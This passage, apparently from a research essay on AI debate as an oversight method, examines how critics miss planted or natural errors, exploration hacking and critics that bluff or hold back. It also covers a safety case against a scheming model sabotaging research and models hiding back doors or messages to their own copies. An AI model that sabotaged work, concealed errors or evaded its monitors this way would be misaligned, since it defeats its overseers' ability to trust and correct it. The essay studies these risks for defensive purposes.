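A developer therefore can't rely on a detection rate from another study. It has to plant errors in its own policy's answers, test the critic it actually trains, and report the detection rate for each kind of error separately.

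#### Why planted errors may be too easy

Mahmud compared planted and natural bugs in the same 42 hardware designs. The planted bugs were small automatic changes, such as a swapped operator, and the natural ones came from language models' failed attempts to write the designs. Across all 12 reviewers, models missed 28 of 504 natural bugs (5.6%) and 9 of 504 planted ones (1.8%). Mahmud suggests that a swapped operator stands out, while a model's own bug is surrounded by code that the model generated to look right.

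The models that wrote those natural bugs had no training against the reviewers. Debate training also selects for errors that the critic misses. Suppose a critic catches 90% of algebra slips and 10% of unstated assumptions. If the two are equally common at first, it catches 50% of errors overall. If training then makes algebra slips ten times rarer but doesn't change how common unstated assumptions are, the critic catches only 17% of the remaining errors. It will still score 50% on a test that plants equal numbers of both.

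Every faulty program in Dong's study had already passed a set of tests, so the results give a rough idea of the effect of one round of selection. A single reading caught 10.7% of these programs on average, whereas 11 of Mahmud's 12 models caught at least 96% of the bugs in the main hardware set. But the two studies used very different models and tasks, and Dong's hidden tests sometimes required behaviour that the instructions never specified, so no reader could be expected to catch those faults.

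Planted errors can be harder for people to spot than natural ones, as McAleese and colleagues found with the bugs they inserted. But their natural bugs came from answers in which a contractor had already pointed out a problem, so that set left out everything people had missed.

One improvement would be to plant errors that resemble those that survive the debate. McAleese and colleagues suggest training models to insert subtle problems that resemble a model's natural mistakes. Bowkis and colleagues propose a contest in which one team has a model hide errors in a collection of research papers and another team tries to find them with AI help. Both methods would produce harder tests, though neither could reproduce a false belief that the policy and the critic share.

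### Training the critic further

Buhl and colleagues suggest a test that requires no ground truth. After debate training ends, the developer freezes the policy and keeps training the critic against it. If the policy's reward doesn't fall much, they count this as evidence against exploration hacking, because extra training would gain the critic little if both debaters had already been playing their best strategies. They list the test among several early ideas and don't claim it gives a guarantee.

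The test could also help to find unexposed flaws, but a fall in reward has two possible causes. In this invented example, 80 of the policy's 100 answers are correct:

| | Correct answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted | Policy's average reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before extra training | 90% | 90% | 0.90 |
| The critic learns to expose real flaws | 90% | 30% | 0.78 |
| The critic learns to bluff | 75% | 90% | 0.78 |

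The reward may fall because a better critic exposed real flaws in the policy's answers, or because the critic only became better at misleading the judge. The DeepMind runs suggest that the second is likely when nothing restrains the critic. The reward falls by the same amount either way, so to tell the two apart, the developer needs ground truth on at least a sample of answers, or an expert who can check whether the new objections are sound.

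A large fall in performance against a trained opponent can reveal a serious weakness in a system that seemed excellent. Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022), in *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, trained an opponent against KataGo, a Go program that plays better than any human. The opponent won more than 97% of its games by luring KataGo into blunders rather than by playing Go well. Human experts could copy the trick. The weakness persisted in versions of KataGo trained to resist the attack, so finding a flaw this way doesn't guarantee that more training will remove it. Unlike in Go, where the rules decide who has won, a critic in a debate can win by fooling the judge.

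If training the critic does not lower the policy's reward, the result is harder to interpret. The policy may have few flaws left, the critic may never come across a critique that exposes them, the judge may ignore such critiques, or the critic may be holding back. Brown and colleagues taught a critic to defer to a liar and found that it recovered slowly under weak judges. In follow-up work still in progress, they report a similar delay when the judge consistently fails to penalise the same set of mistakes. Such a critic could train for a long time without lowering the policy's reward.

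Researchers who study games treat a trained opponent's winnings as a lower bound on how far an ideal opponent could exploit a program. *Beyond Reasoning* (2025) does this with opponents trained against frozen versions of a program that plays Liar's Poker. *Approximate exploitability* (2020) adds that the amount of training an opponent needs is also informative. For debate, this suggests recording how the policy's reward changes as the critic trains, since a flaw that the critic finds in ten steps is more worrying than one that takes ten thousand.

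Planted errors would make a null result more convincing. If the developer mixes some into the frozen answers and the critic learns to expose them, at least the training works and the judge can respond. If the critic doesn't learn to expose even these, its failure to lower the policy's reward is almost no evidence about the policy.

Kenton and colleagues came close to this test twice. In one case, they paired the policy with earlier and later critics, but those critics had trained against a changing opponent and hadn't specialised in beating a frozen one. In the other, they trained critics against a frozen proposer, but they rewarded the critics using ground truth, and the proposer was a standard Gemini 2.5 Flash model that hadn't been through debate training.

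### Repeating the debate

If a debate misses an error half the time, running it five times and rejecting any answer that fails once should let the error through only 0.5⁵, or about 3%, of the time. This works only if each debate has a fresh chance of finding the error. Two critics with the same average can give very different results:

| | Errors missed in one debate | Errors missed in all five |
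|---|---|---|
| Each error has a 50% chance of being missed every time | 50% | 3% |
| Half the errors are always missed, the others never | 50% | 50% |

Real reviewers seem to be somewhere between the two. In Dong's study, one reading caught 10.7% of the faulty programs and eight readings together caught 30.0%. Eight would have caught about 60% if the readings were independent and every program had the same 10.7% chance of being caught in each. Forty readings by six groups of auditors still missed 32 of the 110 faulty programs. Mahmud drew five verdicts per design from each of three models, and all five agreed on 93% to 94% of the designs. Taking a majority vote didn't improve accuracy. These were single reviewers, so a debate might vary more, but sampling the same critic again is unlikely to supply knowledge that it lacks.

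The random checks that Li and colleagues propose avoid this problem, because they don't depend on what the critic suspects.

Repeating the debate removes ordinary errors faster, but it also rejects more correct answers. If false objections sink a correct answer in one debate out of ten, only 59% of correct answers survive five debates. If the developer uses survival as the training reward, repetition can also increase the advantage of hidden errors, which the critic never finds. Suppose a hidden error is slightly less vulnerable to false objections and survives a single debate 95% of the time. Its survival rate is 0.05 higher than a correct answer's after one debate and 0.18 higher after five. By the selection formula at β = 0.1, training on five debates multiplies the ratio of hidden errors to correct answers by about 6, compared with 1.6 for one debate.

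Changing what the reviewers look for is probably more useful. Dong added one sentence to the auditor's instructions, telling it to find what the visible tests didn't cover. The number of faulty programs flagged in a single reading rose from 10 to 25 out of 56. False alarms may have risen too, though the sample was too small to be sure.

Checks that work in different ways can also catch errors that the others miss. In another of Dong's experiments, software compared the numbers in scientific reports with the files they came from. It caught all 49 reports that contradicted their files, but none of the 25 in which someone had put the same false result throughout the report and its files. An AI auditor flagged 23 of those 25.

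### A safety case that allows for some errors

Since nobody can promise to find every error, Buhl and colleagues ask how many a developer could tolerate. They sketch a safety case, a structured, evidence-based argument that a system is safe in a particular setting. Their setting is an AI company that uses a somewhat superhuman model to do AI research. The main danger they consider is that the model sabotages the research, for example by faking results.

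One copy of the model answers researchers' questions and can't run code. Another works in a datacentre with no outside connection. It might run for 12 hours on a question, send back something like a research paper, and then have its datacentre reset. The argument that the second copy is safe rests on four claims:

1. Training has taught the model to play the debate game well, so neither debater could gain much by changing strategy.
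2. When both debaters play well, the model makes mistakes in at most a small share ε′ of cases.
3. During deployment, the error rate stays below a slightly higher bound, ε.
4. A model with error rate ε can't cause an unacceptable outcome in this setting.

The first claim requires a way to rule out exploration hacking, and Buhl and colleagues say none exists yet. For the second, they compare debate with an imaginary process that would explore every argument and counterargument and ask a human to judge each line of argument. Debate should give nearly the same answers as this process with far less work, and those answers should mostly be true. The second claim fails if human judges consistently accept some falsehood.

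For the third claim, every answer and every action in the datacentre still goes through a debate after deployment, and the developer retrains the model on the results every k steps. The final paper gets a stricter check. A specially trained version of the model debates it n times, and the company uses the paper only if it passes every time.

#### What continued training can't remove

Continued training protects against a policy whose behaviour changes after deployment, but not against errors that the debate passes. Buhl and colleagues' bound on the total harm over T decisions has the form

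ρk√T + ρε′T

up to constant factors, where ρ is the most harm that one decision can do. The first term comes from the delay before retraining. Divided by the number of decisions, it shrinks as T grows. The second term comes from errors that remain even when both debaters play well. It contributes ρε′ per decision however long the training continues.

The bound is therefore useful only where ρ is small, which Buhl and colleagues call a low-stakes setting. A few bad suggestions about data storage may waste some computing time, but if a single action could release a dangerous system, even a tiny ε′ would be too large.

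#### Treating each error as the worst possible

Most undetected errors are probably harmless slips. But Buhl and colleagues don't know where the judging fails, and a scheming model might save its errors for the places where they do the most damage. So they assume that every uncaught error is the worst action available to the model. They then argue that successful sabotage would take at least Z bad actions, and that the model can't commit that many in one run.

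The calculation depends heavily on whether errors cluster. Suppose a run has 1,000 actions, the error rate ε is 0.1%, and sabotage takes ten bad actions. The average run then contains one bad action. If errors were independent, the chance of ten or more in the same run would be about 1 in 9 million. But a scheming model with the same average error rate could behave perfectly in nine of every ten runs and commit ten bad actions in the other, making the chance 1 in 10. Under the worst-case assumption, the developer has to use 1 in 10.

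The choice of setting matters at least as much as the error rate. Isolating and resetting the datacentre stops errors from adding up across runs, and the final check on the paper may catch sabotage that got past the debates about single actions. Buhl and colleagues admit that either measure could fail. The model could interfere with the reset, and a paper could mislead readers without containing a false statement.

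In the comments on the forum version of the safety case, one reader worried that a debate might gradually lead human judges to unfamiliar questions that they can't judge reliably. A team member agreed with much of this and suggested looking for debate rules that report uncertainty when the questions differ too much from those people usually get right. The reader doubted that this would keep the method competitive with less careful ones, and the team member had already acknowledged that it might not.

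Buhl and colleagues don't think anyone could make a strong version of this argument with current techniques. The claims about ε′ and ε are the hardest to support by measurement, because even a perfect auditor would need 3,000 clean audits to show that the rate is below 0.1%. For high-stakes settings, Buhl and colleagues offer some early ideas, such as running debates on many candidate actions before the model takes any of them. They also hope that humans are less likely to miss an error when it is severe. That would help greatly if it is true of unintentional mistakes, but a model that chooses its errors would look for severe ones that humans miss.

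### Choosing among answers that all pass

A policy could do harm even if a judge should accept every answer it gives. *Unexploitable search* (Pfau and Irving, 2025) considers tasks with many good answers, such as writing a program or advising on which experiment to run next. A misaligned model could always choose the acceptable answer that best served some goal of its own. It might pick the version of a program that makes a later attack slightly easier, or use its choices to leave hidden messages for other copies of itself.

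In the exploitable search problem, a model earns nearly the maximum reward from the debate while also doing well on a secret second objective. One remedy is to make the model choose at random among the good answers. A common way to encourage this randomness in training is to reward varied output, but a model can earn that reward by changing the names in a program while leaving the same weakness in place.

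Pfau and Irving propose a game instead:

1. Bob sees the question and secretly chooses a rule that labels some answers "evil".
2. Alice, who doesn't know the rule, gives an answer.
3. If the rule doesn't label her answer evil, Alice wins.
4. If it does, Bob wins only if he can produce an answer that scores about as well and isn't evil by the same rule.

Suppose four versions of a program score equally well and one has a back door. If Alice always submits that version, Bob can label it evil, offer one of the others and win every time. He only needs to know that she favours that version, not that it has a back door. Alice's best defence is to pick all four equally often. Bob's best strategy is then to choose one version at random and label the other three evil, which gives Alice a 1 in 4 chance of winning whatever she picks. The back door now appears in a quarter of her programs, so she can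 no longer rely on planting it.

The theory assumes that computing power is unlimited and that every bad answer has a good one close to it with a similar score. Under those assumptions, at least half of Alice's answers are good. To make the game practical, Pfau and Irving suggest that Bob choose his rule by writing a short prompt. An answer would count as evil if the prompt made it less probable. Short prompts can describe meaningful differences between programs but not arbitrary changes of variable names, so Alice would have fewer irrelevant choices to randomise.

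#### Doubts about the game

One commenter thought the idea was heading in the wrong direction. If Bob's rules are good at picking out evil answers, he can also reverse them to label good answers evil. Alice would then have to be evil about half the time to avoid being predictable, even if she would otherwise always have been good. The commenter saw no way to reduce that share to nearly zero.

The reply was that good answers should far outnumber bad ones, so random choice would rarely produce a bad one, and that several evil goals are hard to satisfy at once without losing reward. The commenter objected that this brings back the ideal of choosing evenly among all good answers, which the short prompts were meant to avoid. Even according to the reply, preventing every bad answer would require a very strong assumption, which probably fails for back doors in code. The more realistic aim is to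 stop a model from pursuing the same secret goal across many answers.

The commenter preferred to penalise the policy for departing from what a human would plausibly have done next, as predicted by a model trained to imitate people. This penalty directly discourages strange choices, whereas the game only spreads them out. The objection in reply was that it would hold the policy at human level and require a steady supply of human examples.

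People also disagreed about whether omissions belong here. If a model gives sound advice but leaves out a problem with an experiment, an answer that mentioned it would be better, and a judge who could recognise the problem should reward that answer. On this view, the omission is an ordinary failure to earn the available reward, and a critic could expose it. The new problem arises only when people couldn't recognise the issue even after a good explanation.

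Pfau and Irving's post reports no experiments, but the discussion describes one. Researchers would train a model to write code with security holes, then train it on the game and see whether the rate of holes returned to normal. A return to normal would count in the game's favour, but the model would still make honest mistakes. The game takes the reward as given, so if most of the answers that pass the debate contain a hidden error, choosing evenly among them will usually pick an answer with one.

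### Combining evidence that isn't independent

Some conclusions can be wrong even if every answer behind them is right. Bowkis and colleagues raise this as an objection to using debate to decide whether a company's next model is safe, the question the company most needs to settle. The answer would draw on many studies, each with some uncertainty, and the uncertainties would be related.

Suppose ten papers each have a 10% chance of being misleading, and the next model is dangerous only if all ten mislead. If the papers are independent, the chance that all ten mislead is 1 in 10 billion. Now suppose they all rely on the same theory of how models behave, the theory has a 5% chance of being false, and all ten mislead if it is false. The chance is then at least 1 in 20. The uncertainty stated in each paper could still be correct, so a critic that examined the papers one at a time would find nothing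 wrong.

Papers by AI agents are likely to have more in common than papers by people, because the agents share weights and training data. Some connections will be obvious, such as a shared method, but others won't be visible in any two papers alone. The connections can also change suddenly. If a new model learned to manipulate its own training, every study that had assumed this was impossible would fail at once.

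Debate usually splits a claim into parts that logically imply it, so one false part is enough to decide the dispute. In a safety assessment, the parts are probabilities, and the result depends on how they are related. According to Bowkis and colleagues, most debate rules have no good way to handle this dependence. The objection applies less to prover-estimator debate, which lets the estimator describe connections between subclaims, but somebody still has to judge whether the description is right.

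Relying on fewer papers would simplify the connections, but the company would have to trust whoever chose the papers. Bowkis and colleagues suggest having an agent write a small set of new studies that capture the findings of a large collection. A second agent would try to predict the collection's conclusions from the new studies alone, and the accuracy of its predictions would be the new studies' score. People could read the smaller set more carefully. However, if the whole collection rests on a false assumption, new studies that repeat the assumption can still score well.

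A critic could point out that all ten papers depend on one theory, and a judge could easily confirm this. The judge would then have to decide how likely the theory is to be false and how much of the evidence would no longer hold if it were. People may misjudge such questions in ways that further debate does not correct.
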